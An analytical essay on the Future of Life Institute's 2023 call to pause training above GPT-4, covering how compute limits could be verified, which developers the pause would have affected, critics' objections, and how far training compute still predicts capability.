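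2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, with the settings, the training data in order, and saved versions of the model from different stages. At first the owner gives inspectors only hashes of these records, so its data and methods stay secret.
3. Governments maintain a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factory and updated with every sale.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They visit the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site, where they check the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
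5. For every hash, the owner has to produce a training record that accounts for it. On a small cluster that both sides trust, software repeats a few short stretches of the training and checks that the results roughly match the record. Inspectors can then use the record to establish the run's total compute.

The scheme relies on the fact that a model's parameters at any moment are the almost exact result of everything the developer has done up to then. Shavit thought it plausible, but did not prove, that a cheating developer would find it very hard to invent a different history that led to the same parameters.

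Inspectors would need to examine surprisingly few chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly performs 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. Even with every chip at full speed, it needs about 8,100 of them, or 8.1% of its stock. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have saved at least one during the month. The chance that a randomly chosen chip exposes the run is therefore 0.081 x 0.95, or about 7.7%, and the chance that n inspections all miss it is:

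(1 - 0.077)^n

Inspectors who examined 29 of the 100,000 chips each month would have slightly more than a 90% chance of catching the company. Because they would return every month, using fewer chips for longer would improve the company's odds of escape by less than 5%, according to Shavit's calculations.

A snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. To catch a run by the time it reaches GPT-4's compute, inspectors would have to look for runs of half that size, which takes about 59 inspections a month in this example.

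Worldwide monitoring would take more people, but not an implausible number. Shavit imagined a future with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching any run of 10^25 FLOP within a month of its completion would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

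Shavit called the paper a high-level design and was open about how much of it did not exist.

| Part of the scheme | What existed in March 2023 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip logs | Firmware that only its maker can change, which Nvidia had used to limit cryptocurrency mining | The logging firmware, and the necessary security features on many chips already sold |
| Training records | Research methods for proving how someone trained a model | A method that could withstand a determined cheat, since researchers had already fooled earlier ones |
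| Inspections | Precedents from nuclear and missile treaties | Trained inspectors, agreed procedures and trusted clusters |
| Chip directory | Fewer than two dozen suitable factories, and tracking for export controls | A shared directory, and the whereabouts of chips sold earlier |

The chips already sold were the biggest obstacle to using the scheme for FLI's pause. There were hundreds of thousands, and Shavit warned that governments might be unable to modify or even find many of them. New chips with better security would have gradually made up for this, but not within six months.

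The firmware also had no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone solved that, owners would have to be allowed to exempt some chips, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest. The policy brief mentions none of these difficulties.

### The American reporting line for clusters

In October 2023, the US government took a step towards the tracking FLI had asked for. President Biden's executive order (Federal Register, 2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The requirement provisionally covered machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

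This line was far too high for policing a limit at GPT-4's level. The 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used had a combined peak of:

25,000 x 3.12 x 10^14 = 7.8 x 10^18 FLOP/s

That is about 8% of the reporting line, which would have taken some 320,000 A100s to reach. At 35% utilization, a cluster exactly at the line could repeat GPT-4's training in:

2.1 x 10^25 / (10^20 x 0.35) = 600,000 seconds, or about seven days

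A company with a cluster just below the reporting threshold could therefore have completed about 26 training runs like GPT-4's in six months without reporting the cluster. It would not have had to report the models either, because each would have been well below the order's separate threshold of 10^26 operations. The government would have needed a cluster threshold of about 3.8 x 10^18 FLOP/s, a twenty-sixth of the one it chose, to track every cluster that could repeat GPT-4's training within six months.

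At 35% utilization, a cluster just large enough to be reported under the order would take about 33 days to perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models. The reports would therefore have covered the machines best suited to training the next generation of models.

The Department of Commerce began with a mandatory survey of AI companies in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), companies would report every quarter on clusters they had or planned to acquire within six months, and would have 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The department kept the computing threshold at 10^20 operations per second but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by linking several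 smaller sites. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

The order also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. FLI had wanted such checks on all customers, and verifying a pause by American laboratories would have depended mainly on checking domestic customers, whom these rules left out. President Trump revoked the order four months after the department proposed its reporting rule.

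### Accounting for chip-hours

Even a complete list of clusters would not have shown whether anyone was breaking the pause. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat finding chips and checking how they are used as separate goals, and consider the second much harder.

Inspectors could start locating chips immediately if data-centre owners let them in. They would count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Less intrusively, each chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply shows how far the chip is from that server. But this works only if nobody can extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, and existing chips probably need better protection against that.

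One of Scher and Thiergart's main suggestions for checking how chips are used is to have the owner keep a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors then confirm as many of the entries as they can. The owner complies if the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Checking how chip-hours were used would have worked fairly well on a cluster like the one behind GPT-4. Over six months, 25,000 A100s provide about 110 million chip-hours, and a run of 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP takes about 53 million at 35% utilization. Inspectors who confirmed how a little over half of the hours were used would have known that too few remained for such a run. To rule out a very efficient run at 50% utilization, they would have had to confirm about two-thirds.

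In 2023, inspectors would have had to confirm the entries by ordinary means, such as job records, cloud bills and interviews with engineers. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, citing strong precedents for both. A secret GPT-4-scale run would have occupied half of such a cluster for six months, and it is difficult to see how a company could have hidden that from its own staff.

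All this assumes a company that lets inspectors in, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Scher and Thiergart consider a harder case, in which a government with large resources wants to cheat on a treaty. They call verification in that case "difficult" and say that most of the methods they describe need years of research first. They also think that developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites, which would force inspectors to watch sites with a few thousand chips or fewer. Yet they remain hopeful, because physical access can often make up for missing technology.

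Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring compute can leak commercial and strategic secrets and threaten personal privacy, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing. Monitoring for a pause at GPT-4's level could easily have excluded it in 2023, since only very large clusters mattered.

### GPT-4-scale runs in a single data centre

By the end of 2025, a training run of GPT-4's size was no longer unusually large. According to Lee, Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs a month, or about 70 in the time OpenAI took to train GPT-4. Lee expected the Colossus 2 data centre to more than double that rate by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

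At 35% utilization, 23 runs a month implies a peak speed of about 5 x 10^20 FLOP/s, five times the reporting threshold in Biden's order. A site like this is easy to find, and Epoch AI, which published Lee's figures, estimates the capacity of such data centres partly from satellite images. But these images cannot show which model the chips are training.

The bookkeeping method also becomes much more demanding as data centres grow, because a single GPT-4-scale run uses a smaller share of their time.

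| Site | GPT-4-scale runs possible in six months | Share of chip-hours inspectors must confirm to rule out one |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 25,000 A100s | 2 | 51% |
| Fairwater Atlanta, 2025 | 138 | 99.3% |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, forecast for the end of 2027 | 1,350 | 99.9% |

No company could account for 99.9% of its chip-hours from job records and interviews alone. Ordinary faults and idle time would leave more unexplained hours than a GPT-4-scale run needs. A limit at GPT-4's level was therefore much easier to verify when FLI proposed it than it is now. A limit that rose with the frontier would have avoided much of this problem, because a forbidden run would still have taken up a large part of any data centre.

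Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres, because they consider secret sites hard to detect and the chips all come through a narrow supply chain. Chip tracking would help with undeclared clusters, but not with a small forbidden training run inside a huge declared one.

### Verification tools in 2026

Interest in the subject has grown since AI companies began to talk about slowing down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI laboratories signed an open letter on giving industry and governments "the option to buy time", and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Perrigo (2026) reported in TIME, in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, that a small group of engineers was working on the technology that a slowdown would need.

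The technology for verifying such a pause is still at an early stage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the 2025 "pause button" proposal, includes tamper-proof caps built into chips that would stop a training run at a set number of FLOP. The paper acknowledges that some of its mechanisms were not ready to deploy, especially those that require hardware changes. Amodo, the engineering firm that published *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is building a pilot system for recomputation, in which a verifier repeats some of the declared work and compares the results. The pilot runs on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, while a six-month training run at GPT-4's scale would take thousands of those chips.

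In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) instead proposes starting with company reports. AI companies would regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and independent auditors would check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any restriction short of switching off the chips depends on these audited reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

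*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which each company would log every job in a database, along with the chip-hours it used. Dean and Larsen found that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to check whether a company has cut its research from two-thirds of its compute to a fifth, the kind of shift they illustrate. It is far too coarse to verify a cap at GPT-4's level, because 6% of six months' computation at Fairwater Atlanta would be enough for eight GPT-4-scale runs.

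How hard a pause is to verify also depends on what it restricts. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares two approaches. Under inference-only verification, inspectors confirm that chips only run approved, finished models. Under training verification, they confirm that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui considers training verification arguably more demanding, but it allows some training to continue. FLI's pause would have required training verification, because laboratories could still have trained models up to GPT-4's level.

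Scher and Thiergart describe a fairly simple way to enforce an inference-only rule. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text going into and out of a finished model, but not the far larger flow of updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. They think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to a company's code. But the method would also block many of the smaller training runs that FLI wanted to allow.

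*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that verification tools are not ready to deploy. The post, whose author claims no expertise, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the centres to reopen. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off much more easily than they can confirm that none of its training runs has passed 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP. But a shutdown would also cut off users of existing models, which FLI's pause would not have done.

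## Which developers would the pause have stopped in 2023?

A limit at GPT-4's training compute, applied from 22 March to 22 September 2023, would very probably have stopped Google from finishing Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model of that year. There is no good evidence that any other developer was training above the limit. OpenAI, which many people took to be the letter's target, said it was not training a successor to GPT-4.

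### The six leading developers

The table lists the largest model each company could have been training during the six months. It uses training compute estimates from Epoch AI, which puts GPT-4 at 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP.

| Developer | Model and date of announcement | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Would the pause have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 5.0 x 10^25 | 2.4 | Very probably |
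| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 2.2 x 10^25 | 1.05 | Too close to call |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 1.6 x 10^25 | 0.8 | Probably not |
| Inflection | Inflection-2, November 2023 | 1.0 x 10^25 | 0.5 | No |
| Meta | No 2023 model on Epoch's list | Probably below 10^25 | Below 0.5 | Probably not |
| xAI | No 2023 model on Epoch's list | Probably below 10^25 | Below 0.5 | Probably not |

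Inflection's figure is the most certain because the company published it. Epoch searched Meta's and xAI's releases exhaustively for models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and lists none from 2023. (Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched xAI during the proposed six-month pause.) Epoch checked Anthropic's releases only briefly. It inferred the compute for Claude 3 Opus from the model's test scores, and it is unclear whether Anthropic had started training it by September 2023.

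Epoch's list covers only models that companies have disclosed. If a laboratory started a very large training run that summer and abandoned it, outsiders may never have heard of it.

The answer also depends on where a regulator would have set the limit, because GPT-4's own compute is uncertain. A limit at the lowest plausible figure for GPT-4, 0.9 x 10^25 FLOP, would also have covered Inflection-2 and GPT-4 Turbo, if their developers trained them in those months. A limit at the highest figure, 6.1 x 10^25, or one rounded up to 10^26, would have stopped no developer on Epoch's estimates.

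### When Google trained Gemini Ultra

Google has not published the dates of Gemini's training run. But in a summary of its developer conference on 10 May 2023, seven weeks into the proposed six-month pause, Google (2023) described Gemini as "still in training" and said that it was already seeing impressive abilities, "while still early".

The length of the run narrows the dates further. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), the company trained Ultra in several data centres on a large fleet of TPUv4s, AI chips of its own design. It did not give the number of chips. Outside estimates range from about 57,000 to 77,000. Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.75 x 10^14 FLOP/s, so at 40% utilization the smaller fleet would have needed:

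5 x 10^25 / (57,000 x 2.75 x 10^14 x 0.4) ≈ 8 million seconds, or about 92 days

The larger fleet would have needed 68 days. In either case, Google would have passed GPT-4's compute about 42% of the way through training, after roughly four to six weeks.

A 92-day run that was still going on 10 May cannot have started before 7 February. If it started that day, it would already have used slightly more compute than GPT-4 by 22 March, and Google would have had to stop it at once. With a later start, it would have reached the limit during the pause.

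The main doubt is which Gemini model Google meant in May. Gemini came in three sizes, and Google trained the middle one, Pro, in a matter of weeks with a fraction of Ultra's resources, so the company may have been talking about a smaller version. But Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, wrote on 28 August that the next iteration of Gemini had "already begun training", which suggests that the first was finished or nearly so. Google also needed time to fine-tune and test Ultra before announcing its results in December, which would be hard to do if the run crossed GPT-4's level only after 22 September.

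Epoch's estimate of Ultra's compute is imprecise because it combines test scores with guesses about the hardware. Patel and Nishball expected Google to exceed GPT-4's compute by a factor of five before the end of 2023, which would be about 1.1 x 10^26 FLOP. If they were right, even a limit of 10^26 might have applied to one of Google's runs, though perhaps not during the six-month pause.

Ultra would also have counted as "more powerful" on the plainer reading of the letter. Google reported the best results to date on 30 of 32 benchmarks. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Ultra scored 90.0%, against a previous best of 86.4%, although Google got that score by sampling many chains of reasoning and looking for a consensus.

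If the limit is read as a cap on training compute, Google could have trained Gemini Ultra until it had used as much compute as GPT-4, saved a copy and continued when the pause ended. The remaining 58% of the run would then have taken another six to eight weeks.

### OpenAI and the GPT-5 that was not in training

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April, Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance and said an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). Business Insider reported that he agreed with parts of the letter's "thrust" and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 before releasing it. The letter had asked for a delay in training rather than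 in release.

Altman was right about the earlier version. An archived copy of WIRED's story on the letter, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, quotes the demand with the phrase "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)" after "more powerful than GPT-4". In a note on the same copy, from the evening of 29 March, WIRED explained that an earlier draft of the letter contained an error. By then, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong had told the magazine that the company was not training GPT-5. The final letter omits the phrase, so Altman was criticising a mistake that FLI had corrected two weeks before.

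FLI does not seem to have explained where the claim came from. One possible source is the Morgan Stanley research note about GPT-5's chips, which The Decoder dated to February.

Altman's later statements were consistent with OpenAI's earlier account. On 16 May he told a US Senate hearing that the company had no plans to train the model that would become GPT-5 within the next six months, a period that ran past the end of FLI's proposed pause. On 8 June he said that OpenAI was "nowhere close to it" and was still looking for the new ideas it needed. OpenAI had an interest in how these statements were received, but nothing that has come out since contradicts them.

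Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but SiliconANGLE noted that he had not said the company was pausing work on other models. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo that November. Epoch estimated GPT-4 Turbo's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is better known. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size in either direction would put GPT-4 Turbo between 1.0 x 10^25 and 4.8 x 10^25 FLOP, with GPT-4 near the middle of that range.

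It is also unclear whether OpenAI trained GPT-4 Turbo from scratch or continued training GPT-4. If it continued, GPT-4 Turbo's total training compute would exceed GPT-4's, perhaps by only a few per cent. A regulator who set the limit at exactly GPT-4's compute would then have had to decide whether every update to GPT-4 broke the rule.

A limit based on version numbers would have stopped even fewer developers in these months. A ban on "GPT-5" would have stopped none, because OpenAI was not training such a model and Google's larger model had a different name.

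### Would rivals have caught up?

Many critics thought the pause would hold back the leader while everyone else caught up. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, made this objection in the week of the letter. The blogger wrote that most labs could not train anything larger than GPT-4 in the next six months anyway, so OpenAI "may well be the only AI lab" the pause would affect, and that others might use the time to rush out models of GPT-4's size. The blogger wanted a slowdown, but preferred outside audits of each new generation of models, which would burden every developer.

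In a Twitter thread quoted by a reader of the post, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI progress, added that a smaller lead would give OpenAI more reason to cut corners. On this view, one company well ahead of the rest is safer than several close together, because it has time to slow down when its models become dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said in its FAQ that six months was "not long enough" for other countries to catch up, and the same reply applies to rival companies. FLI also argued that nobody wins by building a system they may not be able to control.

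A company that already had the chips, data and staff in March 2023 could have reached GPT-4's training compute before the pause ended, so the arithmetic is less favourable to FLI than its answer suggests. In August 2023, Patel and Nishball wrote that a handful of firms had more than 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips. They named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, X and Meta as the companies that would have the most computing power per researcher. At 35% utilization, 20,000 A100s could repeat GPT-4's training in about 111 days, and 20,000 H100s could do so in about 35 days.

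Only Google seems to have reached GPT-4's training compute in 2023. Inflection's model, announced in November, used about half as much, and Anthropic came close with a model released a year after the letter. Epoch AI (2024) found few models at 10^25 FLOP or more at the end of March 2024. These companies were already hurrying to match GPT-4, so a pause at a level they had not reached probably would not have made them much faster. FLI's reply was therefore right about most of OpenAI's rivals over six months, though it would have been wrong about a pause of a year or more.

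More importantly, the objection was wrong about which company would have had to stop. OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in that period, so the pause would have had little effect on it, except possibly on some of the work on GPT-4 Turbo. Google, its strongest challenger, did have a bigger model under way. FLI's terms also let OpenAI keep selling GPT-4. The pause would have held back the rival most likely to overtake GPT-4, and so would probably have protected OpenAI's lead.

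Other critics worried about China. Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, thought that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here". Epoch's list supports FLI on a short pause and Hinton on a longer one. The earliest Chinese model on the list with a date in its name is GLM-4, from January 2024, at 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP. It came ten months after the letter and used only a little over half of GPT-4's compute, but it shows that a long pause without China would have let Chinese developers catch up.

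### A larger run on the day the pause ended

FLI asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, but under the letter they could still buy chips, collect data and test ideas on small models during the pause. The Planned Obsolescence post warned that OpenAI, with rivals closer behind, might respond by starting an even larger run than it had planned. In that case, the pause would have done little except intensify competition.

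Barnett made a related argument about hardware. AI has advanced in fairly small steps partly because companies cannot suddenly increase their training compute by, say, a factor of a million. A ban that limited training while chips kept improving and accumulating might make such an increase possible. If a government then lifted the ban abruptly, for example during a war, AI would advance in one large, unpredictable jump. Supporters would foresee this and try to extend the ban, which would make the eventual jump bigger.

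The size of a jump would depend on the length of the pause. Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold per year at the time. Patel and Nishball forecast the same growth rate for Google, from five times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2023 to 20 times by the end of 2024.

| Length of pause | Growth in the largest feasible run |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 year | 4 times |
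| 2 years | 16 times |
| 10 years | about 1 million times |

After a six-month pause, a developer could have trained a model with about twice as much compute as at the start. For comparison, OpenAI had used roughly 70 times as much for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. The developer would have ended up no further along than without a pause, because the growth in chips would have happened anyway. It would only have skipped an intermediate model and the chance to learn from it.

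At this rate, Barnett's factor of a million would take about ten years to reach, so his argument is serious against an indefinite ban but weak against a six-month pause. FLI's pause had no fixed end and could have lasted for years, which makes his argument harder to dismiss. The worry about competitive pressure is more difficult to settle with numbers. OpenAI might well have enlarged its next training run if Google had been about to restart a bigger one, but it also faced that pressure without a pause.

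### No pause followed

None of the leading developers agreed to the pause, and no government imposed one. In March, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause "sort of a collective action problem," Fortune reported, and guessed that the people behind the letter meant it as a conversation starter. Less than two months later, Google announced that Gemini was in training.

Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) co-founder who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working on models more powerful than GPT-4. He blamed a "race to the bottom" that executives could not leave on their own. Jaan Tallinn said in FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that he had signed to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. Another signatory, the psychologist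 Gary Marcus, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

FLI's September recommendations already asked for other measures, including registering large accumulations of computing resources and licensing powerful systems before release. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that Anthony Aguirre now saw the British government's coming AI summit as the best chance of "slowing down" development. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, told Axios that the letter had hurt its own cause by damaging its authors' credibility with AI developers.

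On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that AI had gained new political attention during the year, including President Biden's executive order, the British summit and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act, but that the companies "have not paused". He wrote that "if anything they have sped up", with vast investments in the infrastructure for training even larger models. He concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside" by lawmakers.

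## Does more compute than GPT-4 still mean more capable than GPT-4?

A model trained with more compute than GPT-4 is no longer reliably more capable, because training methods have improved so much since 2023, and so unevenly between companies. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that clearly beat GPT-4 with about a fifth of its training compute, while Meta had used almost twice GPT-4's compute on a model that was barely better than GPT-4. More compute still helps a developer whose methods stay the same.

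### GPT-4's place on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks are a poor way to compare models from different years, because the best models soon get nearly every question right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines about 40 benchmarks into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the formula behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

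- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right.
- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α_b sets how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability.
- σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 4, a model whose capability is half a unit higher scores σ(2), or about 88%. Ho and colleagues chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models with no benchmark in common, provided that enough other models have scores on both models' benchmarks.

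The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the scores to December 2025 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the original GPT-4 has 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. (Epoch adopted a new statistical method in November 2026, so current values may differ a little.)

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led Epoch's index for roughly a year, and that no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and that the lead then changed hands 17 times. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to a rough doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured by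 how long the task takes a person. If that relation held, the 40-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra would amount to eight doublings, or tasks about 250 times as long.

### Models above and below GPT-4's compute

The table lists each model's ECI score and training compute. The compute figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B come from MIRI, and the rest come from Epoch AI. The table leaves out models whose compute Epoch inferred from their test scores.

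| Model | Date | Training FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | ECI (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 x 10^25 | 1 | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 x 10^24 | 0.05 | 125.5 (115.9–128.8) |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 x 10^24 | 0.14 | 125.3 (112.0–127.7) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 x 10^24 | 0.2 | 139.3 (135.2–141.2) |
| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | 5 x 10^24 | 0.2 | 139.6 (134.5–142.7) |
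| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 x 10^25 | 0.5 | 120.9 (107.9–124.4) |
| Grok-2 | December 2024 | 3.0 x 10^25 | 1.4 | 130.4 (122.0–131.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 x 10^25 | 1.6 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 x 10^25 | 1.8 | 127.7 (114.7–131.0) |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 4.6 x 10^26 | 22 | 138.7 (134.5–140.6) |

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are the clearest cases of better models trained with less compute, because their entire score intervals lie above GPT-4's. A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would have allowed both. Llama 3.1-405B is the best example of a model that used more compute than GPT-4 without being clearly more capable. Meta published enough detail for Epoch to calculate its compute with high precision, and its score interval lies entirely inside GPT-4's. Mistral Large crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and scored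 below GPT-4, though it used only about half of GPT-4's compute.

Two pairs in the table show an even weaker link between compute and score. Llama 3.1-405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took nearly the same compute to train and came out seven months apart, but their scores differ by 14 points. Grok 3, from xAI, took more than 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 and scored about the same. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and this partly explains both results.

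The gap also appears on a single test. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and guessing would score 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when researchers released the benchmark. *VeRA* (2026) reports a score of 82.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking. That model has about 37 billion active parameters, so by the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, DeepSeek would have had to train it on about 95 trillion tokens to match GPT-4's compute. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which has 22 billion active parameters (the "A22B" in its name), scores 145.3 on the ECI and would have needed about 160 trillion tokens by the same rule.

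Comparisons are harder for 2026. According to a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute data for closed models are scarce, especially for recent ones.

Much of Epoch's June 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP is uncertain. Only nine of its 33 entries have compute estimates that Epoch labels high-precision. Eight have no estimate, and Epoch included them on other grounds, such as their performance or the developer's hardware. Epoch also found 22 models that it believed to be below 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out.

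Compute remains a fair guide to capability within one family of models. Meta's Llama 3.1 scores 115.5 with 8 billion parameters, 125.1 with 70 billion and 127.7 with 405 billion. But a better method later made up for most of the difference in size. Llama 3.3, which Meta released five months after the 405-billion version, scores 126.9 with 70 billion parameters.

### How fast the necessary compute falls

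Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed level of capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r per year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 after t years is:

2.1 x 10^25 / r^t

If the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls threefold per year, it drops from 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP to about 7.8 x 10^23 FLOP after three years, which is less than a hundredth of a 10^26 limit. Threefold is the most familiar estimate, but it comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and most newer estimates are higher.

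| Source of the estimate | Annual fall | FLOP needed to match GPT-4 after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | 3 times | 7.8 x 10^23 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 2.6 x 10^24 to 9.7 x 10^22 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 9.7 x 10^22 |
| *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10 times | 2.1 x 10^22 |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 5.1 x 10^21 to 9.7 x 10^19 |

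The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its range from a 2024 study. The tenfold figure is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that gives an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several levels of capability, a MIRI researcher drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold a year on a weighted average. The researcher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an interval of 2 to 200.

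A rough version of the same exercise for GPT-4 shows why the answers vary so much. DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2-72B both have almost exactly GPT-4's score. DeepSeek-V2 used 1/21 of GPT-4's training compute and came out 14 months later, which implies that the compute needed to reach that score fell by a factor of about 14 per year. Qwen2-72B used 1/7 of the compute and came out 15 months later, which implies a factor of about 5. However, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Counting from that date, and assuming that the other two models were released soon after training, the factors drop to about 6 and 3. The intervals around all three scores are also wide enough to change the result.

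Ho and colleagues used a different method. They assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. (The logarithm is natural.) They estimated k from families of Llama models, since Meta had trained the members of each family in the same way and differences within a family should come mainly from compute. The average was 0.168. They then found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among leading models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a fall of 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20.

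These figures also show how capable models could have become under a permanent cap at GPT-4's compute. On the paper's unstretched scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Better methods alone would add about 0.3 a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). After three years, a developer that had never exceeded GPT-4's compute would have reached about 2.5, the level of OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025.

That projection is probably too high if every developer obeyed the cap, because some of the measured progress depends on large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without well-known innovations, such as better optimizers and ways of encoding word order. Together, the innovations they tested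 reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

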